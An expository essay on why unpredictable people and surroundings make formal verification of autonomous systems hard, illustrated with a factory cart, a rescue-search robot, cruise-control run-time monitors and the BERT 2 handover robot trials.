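# Unpredictable people and surroundings as an obstacle to verifying autonomous AI systems

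## What a proof of safety must assume about the world

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Researchers now want to apply it to autonomous systems, which choose their own actions with little human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, drones, warehouse robots and software agents. These systems work among people and in surroundings that their designers do not control. Pulling out of a side road, for example, can end well or badly depending on what somebody else does a second later. Any proof that such a system is safe must therefore include a description of what people and surroundings may do, and the proof applies to the real world only if that description is right. Exhaustive checking of a model and ordinary testing, which are also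 forms of verification in the wider sense, depend on a description of the world in the same way.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual scheme, in which a verification tool takes a model of the system, S, a model of the environment, E, and a required property, Φ. The tool reports whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it doesn't, the tool normally gives a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends in a violation. All three inputs are hard to specify once the system contains machine learning. A neural network is awkward to model, for example, and it is far from clear what Φ should be for a module that distinguishes pedestrians from other objects. Engineers at least build the system and can choose Φ, but E has to represent everything outside the system that can affect the outcome, including people, and nobody designed that environment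 to be analyzed.

### A cart, a corridor and a worker

An invented example shows how much depends on E. A loaded cart crosses a factory corridor five metres wide at one metre per second. Time is divided into half-second steps, so the cart moves half a metre per step and crosses in ten steps. It needs one metre to stop once it starts to brake. A worker stands beside the cart's path, at the three-metre mark. In each step the worker may stay put, move into the path or move back out of it, and the cart brakes whenever its sensor detects someone in the path. S is the cart, E is the worker, and Φ is the requirement that the moving cart never hits the worker.

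This E is nondeterministic, meaning that several next events are possible at each step and the model gives no probabilities for them, so a proof has to cover them all. One worker with three choices at each of ten steps can produce 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. A second worker raises the choices per step to nine and the sequences to 9^10, about 3.5 billion, and a third raises the sequences to about 206 trillion. Verification tools merge sequences that lead to the same situation instead of checking each one separately, and they can handle very large models. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than ten billion states each. But each added person multiplies the work, and real people have more than three choices at each step.

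If the worker may make any choice at any step, Φ fails. The tool would return a counterexample such as the worker staying put for five steps, while the cart approaches to within half a metre, and then stepping into its path. The cart needs a metre to stop. A single bad sequence among the 59,049 is enough to make Φ fail.

The analysis can now add an assumption, which is a stated limit on what the worker will do. The assumption is that the worker never steps into the path once the cart is within one metre. The proof has two cases. If the worker enters the path while the cart is more than a metre away, the cart brakes and stops before reaching the worker. If the worker is out of the path when the cart comes within a metre, then by assumption the worker stays out until the cart has passed. The two never meet in either case, so Φ holds. The cart and the requirement are the same in both analyses,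 so the verdict changed because E changed.

The assumption is enough to prove only safety. The cart could still fail to get across within ten steps, because the worker may step in early and stay there. To prove that the cart gets across in time, the engineer needs a further assumption about how long people stand in the way.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states the general principle that a guarantee about a model becomes a guarantee about the real system if its assumptions hold for that system in its real environment. If the assumptions fail, the theorem is still true of the model, but nobody should rely on it in the building. The paper surveys 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance from 2014 to 2024, and finds that researchers rarely state assumptions in a precise and testable form.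 It excludes statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because no event could count as a violation. By that standard, "the worker keeps out of the last metre" counts as an assumption, since a camera could check it while the cart runs, but "our workers are sensible" does not. The survey has a category for human behaviour but leaves out research on human interaction with such machines, so its counts are a poor guide to how often engineers make assumptions about people.

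### Choice, chance and the unforeseen

Suppose the factory has watched the corridor long enough to estimate that in one crossing out of a hundred, the worker steps in when the cart can no longer stop. The claim that this never happens is then false, and a probability is more useful. If the event has probability p per crossing, the chance of at least one such event in n independent crossings is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, this chance passes one half at the 69th crossing and reaches about 63% at the 100th. A cart that makes a hundred crossings a day would therefore more likely than not hit someone on its first day.

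Probabilistic model checking automates this kind of calculation for systems far too large to work out by hand. In the simplest models, Markov chains, every next step has a known probability. Markov decision processes add choices with no assigned probability, and the tool computes the worst case over all of them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe computer security models in which nondeterminism represents whatever an attacker might do and probability represents the random numbers in the protocol. The cart can be modelled in the same way. Suppose its brakes fail on one crossing in a thousand, and the worker keeps out of the last metre but is otherwise free to do anything. In the worst case, the worker steps in early and stays there, so the probability of a collision is at most 0.001 per crossing.

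If it is not known how often the worker makes each of the three choices, the model should treat the choice as nondeterministic. The analysis must then plan for the worst choice the worker could make. Giving each choice a probability of one third would assume that all three are equally likely, and the tool would return a precise figure based on an assumption with no evidence for it.

Even a measured probability is an estimate. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.01, the factory needs about 300 crossings without a late step. Rarer events require far more data. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. Showing this with the same confidence would take about three million accident-free hours, and Leahy and colleagues point out that gathering such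 data on the road means running an unverified system for all that time. One remedy is to give the model a range for p instead of a single value. If the factory knows only that p is between 0.005 and 0.02, the chance of at least one late step in a hundred crossings is between 39% and 87%. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list "uncertain" or "robust" Markov models among the newer tools for handling such ranges. The formula also assumes that late steps are independent. If workers hurry at the end of a shift, late steps will cluster and the formula will give the wrong answer.

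Recent systems mix different ways of modelling people too. In the planning framework of *FormIDEAble* (2026), some human decisions are adversarial choices that the machine can observe and respond to. Others are hidden from it, and a predictor estimates how strongly the person leans towards each. A solver then looks for a plan that minimises expected cost while keeping the probability of safety above a threshold. The guarantee holds "under the assumptions encoded in the model", one of which is that the predictor's estimates are good.

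Some events are missing from E altogether, rather than listed with a low probability, so the tool can treat them neither as a choice nor as a chance. For example, a pallet might slide off a shelf and make the worker jump into the cart's path, or a visitor might crouch below the height of the sensor to tie a shoelace. Leahy and colleagues, who wrote for a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, treat such "unknown unknowns" as a main obstacle to verifying autonomous systems. They write that nobody can model an unknown aspect of the environment, so the designer falls back on expectations about what could happen. They see the problem as worst where a system runs in a setting its designers did not have in mind, where the setting changes over time, or where the system itself changes the setting. The cart could easily change its own setting, because workers who learn that it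 always brakes may stop looking before they step out. The figure of one in a hundred, measured before they learnt this, would then be out of date.

If the engineer adds a catch-all to E, so that anything may appear anywhere at any time, Φ fails for every cart that moves. The usual defence is to restrict where the system works. The car industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which engineers designed a driving system to function, such as places, weather, time of day and traffic. For the cart, it might be a dry floor, day shifts and trained staff only. Leahy and colleagues want to extend the idea beyond roads, for instance to people's homes, which vary in quite different ways.

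They also distinguish two failures that look alike from the outside. The cart may be outside its domain because the floor is wet, or it may be inside the domain but have a wrong model of it, because trained staff on a dry floor step in more often than expected. A sensor can detect a wet floor. The second failure is harder to detect, and Leahy and colleagues say that current methods for spotting unusual data or broken requirements are not designed to find it. Narrowing the domain enough removes much of the problem, but the system may then no longer count as autonomous. The working group calls a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous, however clever it is, because the plant strictly controls everything the robot can meet. Fencing off the cart's path would make the cart automated in the same sense.

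### Why people are harder to model than hardware

The classic successes of formal verification include device drivers, the programs through which a computer operates its disks and printers, and cache coherence protocols, which keep several processors' copies of the same data consistent. Seshia and colleagues note that these all have a well-defined interface between the system S and its environment E. A disk, for example, can affect its driver only through a fixed set of signals. The engineer may not know which signal will come next but can list them all, so a nondeterministic E that allows any of them in any order is often good enough.

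No such list exists for a person. For an autonomous car in city rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can define all the variables E should contain, let alone all the ways they might change. The corridor is far simpler but poses the same problem. The worker's position matters, and a sensor can measure it. It also matters whether the worker is wearing headphones, is late for a break, has seen the cart, or thinks it is a forklift with a driver, and most of this can't be observed from outside. People also react to the machine and, unlike a disk, to what they expect it to do.

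Researchers have modelled humans both as nondeterministic and as random processes, and have tried to learn the model from data. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. The result depends on which features of the situation the designer included and on the amount and quality of the data. If nobody in the data wears headphones, the learned model has no basis for predicting what someone wearing them will do. Seshia and colleagues therefore ask for guarantees on the accuracy of models of human behaviour, and for the models to represent the remaining uncertainty. This is hard to satisfy in a proof, because guaranteeing accuracy requires further assumptions about whether future workers will behave like past ones.

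### Too many behaviours or too few

When the environment model E cannot be exact, the traditional approach is to over-approximate, so that E allows every real behaviour and some impossible ones. If the cart hits nobody under every behaviour in this larger set, it hits nobody under the real ones, so a proof of safety can be trusted. A model that leaves out something people really do gives no such guarantee.

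If E allows too much, the tool can raise false alarms, which are reported failures that rely on behaviour the model allows but that would not occur. Suppose that E allows the worker to be anywhere in the corridor from one step to the next. The tool may then report a collision in which a worker who stood four metres from the path is in front of the cart half a second later, which would require an average speed of eight metres per second from a standing start. The engineer can remove this false alarm by capping the worker's speed in E, which limits the positions the worker could reach in that time.

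However, workers do step in late at a normal walking pace, though perhaps rarely, so a report of that collision is correct. Telling correct reports from spurious ones takes knowledge of people that the tool lacks. An engineer can do this quickly for a corridor, but for rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect over-approximate models to produce so many spurious reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

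An engineer can also keep E broad and change S. A cart that stands still whenever anyone is in the corridor meets Φ whatever people do. Less drastically, the cart could run at half speed. Braking distance falls with the square of speed, so it drops from a metre to 25 centimetres, and the worker now has to keep out only of the last quarter-metre. The crossing takes ten seconds instead of five. (It also takes twenty steps instead of ten, and 3^20 is the same 3.5 billion that two workers produced at full speed, so the slower cart is the harder one to check by brute force.)

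The cart loses what is called permissiveness, or how freely a system can act within its safety rules. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, warn that engineers who constrain a system clumsily may end up with one that is "safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous". The three adjustments trade off against each other. If the engineer assumes nothing about the worker, the cart mostly waits, and making it fast requires assuming more.

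### What a computer can decide

Even with S, E and Φ written down exactly, verification may be impossible. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2022) studied agents controlled by a neural network. The network maps the current state of the environment to an action, and the environment then moves to one of several possible next states. They proved that verifying whether the system will ever reach a given kind of state, with no limit on the number of steps, is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every such system.

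The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of an agent and its environment. The environment's state stores the machine's tape in the digits of two real numbers, one for the part to the left of the reading head and one for the part to the right. Each step of the system performs one step of the machine. The system reaches the chosen state exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts. The environment is deterministic, with exactly one next state each time. The difficulty comes from unlimited time and from numbers with unlimited digits, so it would remain even if people were perfectly predictable, and human freedom of choice adds to it.

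Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable but still hard to solve. For properties that look k steps ahead in an environment with b possible next states, the set of constraints that the tool must solve can grow in proportion to b^k. With b = 3 and k = 10, as in the corridor, the factor is 59,049. The general bounded problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. The narrower problem of checking whether the system stays safe for k steps is coNP-complete, about as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

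Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool on a small game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake of nine tiles, two of them holes, and may slip to either side of its chosen direction. Looking up to ten steps ahead, they found that the trained agent always avoided the holes but was not guaranteed to reach the goal by a given step. Their other test, on aircraft collision avoidance, shows how a model can simplify a person's behaviour. A pilot told by the system not to descend might accelerate upwards at any rate between a quarter and a third of the acceleration of gravity, but the model allowed only three values from that range. A proof of safety from the tool covers those three values, and extending it to the rates in between would need a further argument.

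Undecidability rules out a method that always works, but not methods that often do. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, gave an algorithm for verifying properties without a time limit for agents whose networks carry a memory from step to step. The algorithm is sound, meaning that the proofs it finds are correct. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, then verified such unbounded properties on standard test environments with one agent and with several, and cut the time for verifying bounded properties by a factor of about ten. Such progress gives faster answers for a given E, but no solver checks whether E resembles the corridor.

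### Engineering practice

In June 2024, 30 participants took up that question, among many others, at a week-long workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. The workshop covered verification techniques, the engineering of real-world systems and software architecture. Farrell and colleagues published the report two years later. They mainly argue that engineers must attend to reliability throughout a system's life, from the first requirements to changes after deployment, and cannot leave it to a late round of verification. They name the modelling of open, changing and only partly observable environments as a central challenge for verification, and they describe a "reality gap" between models and deployed machines. One of their eleven case studies is a robot arm that grasps space debris. Its engineers had formalised 20 requirements, proved some properties in advance and monitored others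 during operation. Trials on a physical testbed still revealed hardware limits that affected requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

Several of their examples concern an earlier step, in which the machine has to work out what is in front of it. The training data may include too few people with umbrellas for the machine to recognise them reliably. The machine may also mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. For the cart, such an error would invalidate the proof even if the worker behaved normally, because the two-case argument assumes that the sensor registers everyone who steps in.

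Farrell and colleagues observe that most systems their owners call "real-world" operate under tight limits on where they work, what they do or whom they deal with, and are reliable only within those limits. They consider this sound engineering in many cases. They also hold that absolute safety can never be guaranteed for a system that interacts with an unpredictable environment, and conclude that the law must settle who is responsible when an accident happens. Their report is the considered opinion of specialists, many of whom build verification tools, and its timetable is cautious. They estimate that languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees are 10 to 20 years away, and that systems that monitor and verify themselves are more than 20 years away.

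## A search robot whose proof needs the person to stand still

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) modelled a robot searching collapsed buildings for a survivor after an earthquake. They reduced the search area to a grid of nine squares with one person somewhere on it. The robot detects the person only when both are in the same square. The researchers could prove some results from the robot's program alone, but others only by assuming something about the person.

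### How the robot searches

The researchers wrote the program in Gwendolen, a language for programs with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is an entry in the program's data, such as "this square is empty", and it can be false. A goal is a situation the program is meant to bring about, in this case one where the robot can leave the area. An intention is a goal for which the program has chosen a plan. Each plan lists the event that triggers it, the beliefs that must be in the data for it to apply, and the steps to take.

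The robot moves to any square it has not checked. If its sensors report a person there, it records the find and sends the location to a second robot, which lifts rubble. Otherwise it marks the square as empty and moves to another unchecked one, never returning to a marked square. When it has marked all nine squares as empty, it concludes that the area is empty and that it can leave.

To verify the program, the researchers used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible run. Theirs runs the actual program instead of a simplified model of it. The program detects people only through its sensors, so the checker has to supply the sensor reports. Each time the program reads its sensors, the checker explores both the case where the robot detects a person and the case where it does not. These reports don't depend on where a person actually is, so in some runs the robot detects someone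 in an empty area. This is a very coarse over-approximation, but it means the researchers don't have to model the world.

They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited each of the nine squares. Both results hold for every possible sequence of sensor reports, so a robot with a dead sensor also satisfies them if it tours the nine squares, marks each as empty and leaves.

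### From believing to finding

A rescue service would want to know that the robot finds the survivor. To prove this, Dennis and colleagues had to add two assumptions about the world. The first is that the equipment works, meaning that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when one is in its square, and believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there. The second is that the person stays in one square for the whole search.

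The proof starts by assuming that the robot never believes it sees the person. By the earlier result, it will eventually believe it has visited every square, including the person's. Its motors work, so it actually reaches that square, and the person is still there. Its sensors work, so it believes it sees the person, which contradicts the assumption. So at some point the robot believes it sees the person, and because its sensors work, the two are then in the same square. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for the nine-square grid.

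If the person can move, the proof fails. Suppose the robot has checked the left-hand column and is starting on the middle one when the survivor, at the far end of the middle column, crawls into the left-hand column. The robot checks the remaining squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors have worked perfectly, and everything the researchers proved about its beliefs is still true. Searching the grid repeatedly would not fix the proof, because the model would still allow the person to always be in a square other than the one the robot is checking.

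Dennis and colleagues made it an explicit condition of the theorem that the person stays still, because users can easily miss assumptions buried in a model's code. This assumption is reasonable for someone pinned under rubble, but much less so for someone dazed and wandering.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue that engineers should verify what an autonomous system decides rather than the effects of its decisions. The usual safety requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". They replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the system believes". The engineer proves that the system never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad, but does not guarantee what will actually happen.

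One of their reasons is practical, because nobody can be certain what an action will lead to without a perfect model of the world. The other is an analogy with people. Someone who considers all the available information and competently makes the safest choice counts as acting safely, even if the choice turns out badly. Aircraft certifiers usually assume that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe and don't examine the pilot's intentions further, but an engineer can check how a program chooses its actions.

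The group also applied the approach to a satellite's control program. The program cannot guarantee that the satellite will stay on its path, since a leaking fuel line might push it off. But the group could prove that if the satellite believes it is off the path, it will form an intention to return. Some attempted proofs failed and exposed bugs, including one that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once if a new order arrived while it was recovering from a fault.

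This kind of proof is useful for questions of responsibility. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the limit wrong with one that speeds because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident. A regulator would want to know which it was, and explicitly represented beliefs make it possible to find out.

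However, people are also responsible for what they should have known. Believing the road was clear does little to excuse a driver who hits a cyclist without having looked. The search robot believes the area is empty partly because a programmer chose the rule that a checked square stays empty and need not be checked again. If the robot leaves someone behind, the proof rules out a fault in its decision to leave. Investigators would then examine the belief and the programmer's choice of rule.

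The proof establishes much less about safety, because a robot with no information about danger would also meet the requirement never to choose an option it believes to be dangerous. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that someone must separately analyse how accurate and reliable the robot's beliefs are, and they leave that to other methods. They also want to add probabilities, so that an engineer could prove that a system never picks an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives.

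### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Verification also takes more time and more states when perceptions can arrive in any combination. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, studied a cruise control with 16 possible combinations of inputs at every step. Its four yes-or-no inputs were whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Checking that the car would always eventually be either braking or, as far as it could tell, safe took 32 minutes and 4,906 states. When the researchers assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, the check took about eight minutes and 1,677 states.

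Such assumptions can be necessary for verifying larger programs. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), the same group tried to verify a program controlling a simulated Mars rover. The checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them.

The group first outlined its answer to the risk of a wrong assumption in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*. Engineers write the assumptions down once, in a notation that describes which sequences of events can occur. From this description, software generates both the environment for the proof and a run-time monitor, a program that watches the real system and reports any event that the description rules out. If the monitor raises an alarm during testing, the engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof.

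They tested this on a cruise control they had altered to never override the driver. With no assumptions about the driver, the safety property is false, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. The checker proved the property under the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. In a motorway simulation, a driver who broke this assumption could make the car crash. The monitor correctly reported the violation, but only at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, so it gave no advance warning.

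In the rover test, the researchers made the camera mast fail to open on command, and the monitor reported nothing until the rover next turned its wheels. The assumption was that the command causes the mast to open, with no deadline, so the monitor could detect the failure only when a different event occurred instead. Computing speed contributed little to the delay, since the monitors in the 2021 study needed well under a millisecond to process an event.

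### Assumptions that fail early enough

In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) makes early warning part of the search for assumptions. The engineer analyses the system to find out what it needs from its surroundings, instead of trying to describe the whole environment. The aim is to find the weakest sufficient assumption, the one that rules out the fewest behaviours while still guaranteeing the requirement. The system must be able to monitor this assumption efficiently with its own sensors, and the assumption should fail well before the requirement does. These demands can conflict, and Seshia and colleagues had conceded in their earlier paper that an engineer may have to settle for a stronger assumption than necessary to get one that a machine can monitor and a human operator can understand.

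The search robot can find the person even if they move, as long as they never enter a square it has already checked. The person is then always in an unchecked square, and the unchecked squares eventually run out. The robot can't monitor whether this condition holds, because it senses only the square it is in. A drone overhead could detect when the person enters a checked square, and the robot could then simply mark that square as unchecked and search it again. The robot still succeeds if the person enters checked squares only a limited number of times.

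In traffic there is less time to react. Seshia's main example is a driverless car travelling at 20 metres per second past a line of five slow cars, any of which might pull out. The driverless car needs 40 metres to stop. Three of the slow cars are farther away than that, so they may do anything. The nearest must move sideways at less than one metre per second, and the second nearest at less than half a metre per second. The driverless car measures these speeds every few milliseconds. If either is too high, the driverless car must act, for instance by switching to a more cautious mode.

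Such limits are easy to get wrong. Seshia allows two seconds for the stop, but steady braking from 20 metres per second over 40 metres takes four, since the average speed is ten. The lanes in Seshia's example are three metres wide and the cars two, so cars centred in neighbouring lanes are one metre apart. A car drifting sideways at a quarter of a metre per second can close that gap in four seconds. By the same reasoning, the limit for the second car should be half the published figure, and a monitor using the published one could miss a dangerous drift.

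Seshia also describes an algorithm that finds assumptions automatically. It treats the environment as an opponent and builds a graph of all the ways this opponent can force a violation. It then looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that can be cut so that no path leads from the start to a failure. Each cut becomes a move that the proof assumes the environment will not make. The engineer can require every cut to lie at least T steps before a failure, which gives a human driver T steps to take over. In a small test, a car had to keep another car in sight while a third could block its view. The algorithm returned three forbidden moves, with one step of warning. Cutting earlier gives more warning, but it may also forbid moves that would have turned out harmless, so the driver has to take over unnecessarily. Seshia notes that the method is hard to scale and relies on a highly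 simplified model of the sensors.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that periodic checks cannot protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. The factory cart is close to this case, because by the time a camera sees a foot in the last metre, it is too late to brake. A useful monitor would have to react earlier, such as when a worker walks towards the path, but the cart would then brake for many people who were about to stop anyway.

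A monitor may also be unable to tell whether an assumption holds. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends that monitors distinguish "unknown" from "established" and "violated". If dust covers the search robot's lens, the robot sees nobody, and a monitor that treats this as normal would wrongly count the sensor assumption as satisfied. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also calls for designers to work out which events a monitor can observe and when it can soundly detect a violation. It suggests that large AI models could help draft the monitoring rules, though this is a research agenda, not a finished tool.

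### After the alarm

An alarm means that the system's guarantee may no longer apply. The proof doesn't establish what the system should do then, because it covers only situations in which the assumption holds. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later overview of the group's work, Dennis explicitly leaves the choice of response open, but lists logging the violation, handing over to a human and entering a fail-safe mode as options. The right choice depends on how dangerous the situation is, which the alarm may not indicate. A driver who presses both pedals at once violates an assumption of the cruise-control proof, but Ferrando and colleagues point out that this might not cause a crash.

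Stopping, the natural default, can create a new danger, for example when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore asks designers to specify in advance, for each assumption, the signal to watch and how often it updates, the alarm threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. The cruise-control experiment had a signal and an alarm rule, but the monitor only logged the error. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) addresses the missing response with enforcers, which observe a system's outputs and correct them. Its specifications also cover the time between sensor readings, when an ordinary monitor may miss a violation.

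Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, complain that engineers often treat assurance during development and during operation as separate tasks, which leaves them with arguments that cannot adapt when something changes. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) present SAVE, a recent attempt to join the two. Their test case is an autonomous ship among crewed vessels. Before deployment, engineers list the situations the ship may meet and use test data to estimate the probability that each leads to another or to a failure. During operation, SAVE updates these probabilities. If the ship no longer meets its safety requirements, SAVE blocks the most dangerous situation in the model and recalculates, repeating this until the requirements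 hold or it reaches a limit (four situations in the tests).

Vázquez and colleagues report on 20 simulated variants in which unexpected conditions, such as faster vessels, made the ship violate its requirements. SAVE found a controller that met them in 14. But the requirements were very lax. One allowed any probability below 95% of a near-collision within the next 50 situations, so a ship could meet it and still be far more likely than not to have one. SAVE also blocks a situation by treating it as one the ship never leaves, so no failure can follow from it in the model. In the case study this corresponds to an emergency stop, but the other vessels keep moving, so the new guarantee depends on a further assumption about what their crews will do.

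## A robot handing over an object: giving human behaviour probabilities

The proof for the search robot assumed that the survivor never moves. When people usually, but not always, behave as hoped, an engineer can instead use probabilistic model checking to compute how often the system will succeed. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, tried this on a robot that hands objects to people and compared the computed figure with results from a simulator and from ten volunteers.

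### The task and the first model

BERT 2, a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helps a person assemble a table by handing them the legs. The person tells it to start. It picks up a leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies that they are ready too, looks at the leg and pulls on it gently. The robot then checks whether the person's head points towards the leg (gaze), whether the person is taking its weight (pressure) and whether a hand is on it (location). The robot opens its hand if all three conditions hold, and otherwise keeps the leg.

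Webster and colleagues required at least 95% of handovers to succeed for use in a factory, or at least 60% for use in a research laboratory. They also drew up safety requirements based on the standards for industrial and care robots. One was that the robot must never release the object to someone who isn't ready.

The researchers wrote the formal model for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. It has about 300 lines and nine modules, four of which describe the human. The model includes a probability that the person loses interest and leaves the task, but the researchers set this to zero. They also assumed that the person's gaze, pull and hand position are always correct. They were studying the robot's reliability in what they call the typical use case, where the person knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed. They had no data on the sensors, so they guessed that each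 would be right 95% of the time.

PRISM computed a success rate of 99.9995%. The rate is this high because the modelled person never makes a mistake and the robot can keep reading its sensors until all three conditions hold or it runs out of time after 100 seconds. If each round of readings is independent, all three sensors are right in a given round with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so the chance of six bad rounds in a row is below one in 100,000.

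### Dropped legs and gentle pulls

The simulator ran the robot's real control program in a virtual world with realistic physics, where a floating head and hand represented the person. In early runs the leg sometimes slipped out of the robot's grip, which the researchers had not considered when they wrote the formal model, and 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. The problem was less common with the real robot, which dropped the leg only three times when it picked up and carried one 100 times.

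Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice. In three trials the motion-tracking system briefly lost track of the leg and recorded it in the wrong place, so the robot failed to detect the hand on it. In the other seven failures the pressure reading stayed below the threshold. Webster and colleagues reviewed the recordings and attributed all seven to volunteers pulling more gently than in other trials.

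They nevertheless counted these seven as errors of the pressure sensor, because the volunteer was visibly pulling and the sensor missed it. This is defensible, but it means that they formally modelled the most common cause of failure, variation in how people pull, as a property of the robot's hardware, and still modelled the person as perfect. A care home with the same robot could see a very different failure rate if its residents pulled more gently than the Bristol volunteers.

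### Bringing the three methods into line

The researchers next adjusted the simulator to match the trials. They gave objects more realistic weights and materials, made the tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from five newtons to one by trial and error. In 500 new runs, 439 handovers succeeded, or 87.8%. In one run the control program crashed because it could not handle the arm's movement-planning module failing to respond in time. This crash had not occurred in the 100 human trials, but such a rare fault could easily be missed in so few.

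The formal model took longer to fix. The sensors could have failed in 98 of the 100 trials, as the other two had ended with a dropped leg. Pressure sensing failed in seven of the 98, location sensing in three and gaze sensing in none. When Webster and colleagues entered these rates, the computed success rate stayed at almost 100%, because the modelled robot could still try again after a bad reading. But they had measured failures per handover, not per reading. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), an earlier simulation study of the same task, describes a control program that makes one decision and ends the handover if any condition fails. The model had therefore allowed retries that this program did not.

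Limiting each sensor to one reading per handover reduced the computed figure to 90.0%. Adding a 2% chance of dropping the leg reduced it to 88.2%, and adding the 0.2% chance of a crash, taken from the simulator, reduced it to 88.0%.

Someone adding a distracted person to this model could make the same mistake about units. The model applies the probability of losing interest at every tick of its clock, which is a tenth of a second. Even at 1% per tick, the person would more likely than not leave within ten seconds, because that period contains a hundred ticks, like the cart's hundred crossings. Timing is a problem in other models too. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a PRISM model of a farm robot in which the human, the robot and its detection system each proceed at their own pace, and notes that this is difficult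 to represent with a single clock.

### How much the agreement is worth

Webster and colleagues argue that agreement between three methods gives more confidence than the trials could alone. The comparisons were useful because they exposed the dropped legs, the crash and the second chances. The final agreement is much weaker evidence, because the researchers had tuned both the simulator and the formal model to the trials they were compared with. The formal model's answer of 0.880 is the product of the measured rates (91/98 × 95/98 × 0.98 × 0.998), which could have been worked out on a calculator. The researchers would have needed new volunteers to find out whether either model can predict anything.

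*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes a similar cycle for a robot and a worker who assemble parts together. It models the worker as a script of gestures with random timing, and any discrepancy is a reason to revise the script, the interaction rules or the time limits. The cycle ends when none of these needs revising. Such a cycle can end with a model that fits only the people observed so far.

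The observed success rate of 88% meets the laboratory requirement but not the factory one. If the 100 trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 93%, and both conclusions would hold. However, four of the ten volunteers had no failures, and two others had seven of the 12. The researchers found no significant effect of robotics experience or of practice during the trials, but they did not test whether individuals differed. The variance between volunteers was nearly twice what chance would produce if everyone had the same success rate, although with ten people this could still be luck. A rough interval that treats the ten volunteers, not the 100 trials, as the sample runs from 78% to 98%. The robot may well miss the 95% requirement, but the evidence for this is weaker than the first interval suggests.

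The volunteers were also easy for the robot to work with. Eight of the ten were roboticists, all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and the researchers had asked them to try to complete the task. Webster and colleagues say that their figure applies only under these conditions. It gives little idea of how the robot would do with a tired worker on a night shift, though I would guess it would do worse.

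Nobody really tested the safety requirement. Every volunteer was ready in every trial, so no trial could show whether the robot would release a leg to someone who wasn't. With no such cases to measure, the researchers set the rate of false "ready" signals to zero. PRISM then reported that the requirement holds with probability 1, as it was bound to, because the modelled person is always ready. The simulator found no violations in 53 runs, but its check counted the person as ready whenever the sensors reported it. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had generated random sequences of human actions, including some that break the rules of the handover, but they assumed perfect sensors. Neither study reports results for a careless person and a faulty sensor together, which could lead the robot to drop a table leg on someone's foot.

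The trials did reveal a different safety problem. In 20 of 98 recorded trials, the robot exceeded its speed limit at the start. PRISM could not have found this because the formal model contains no speeds or distances.

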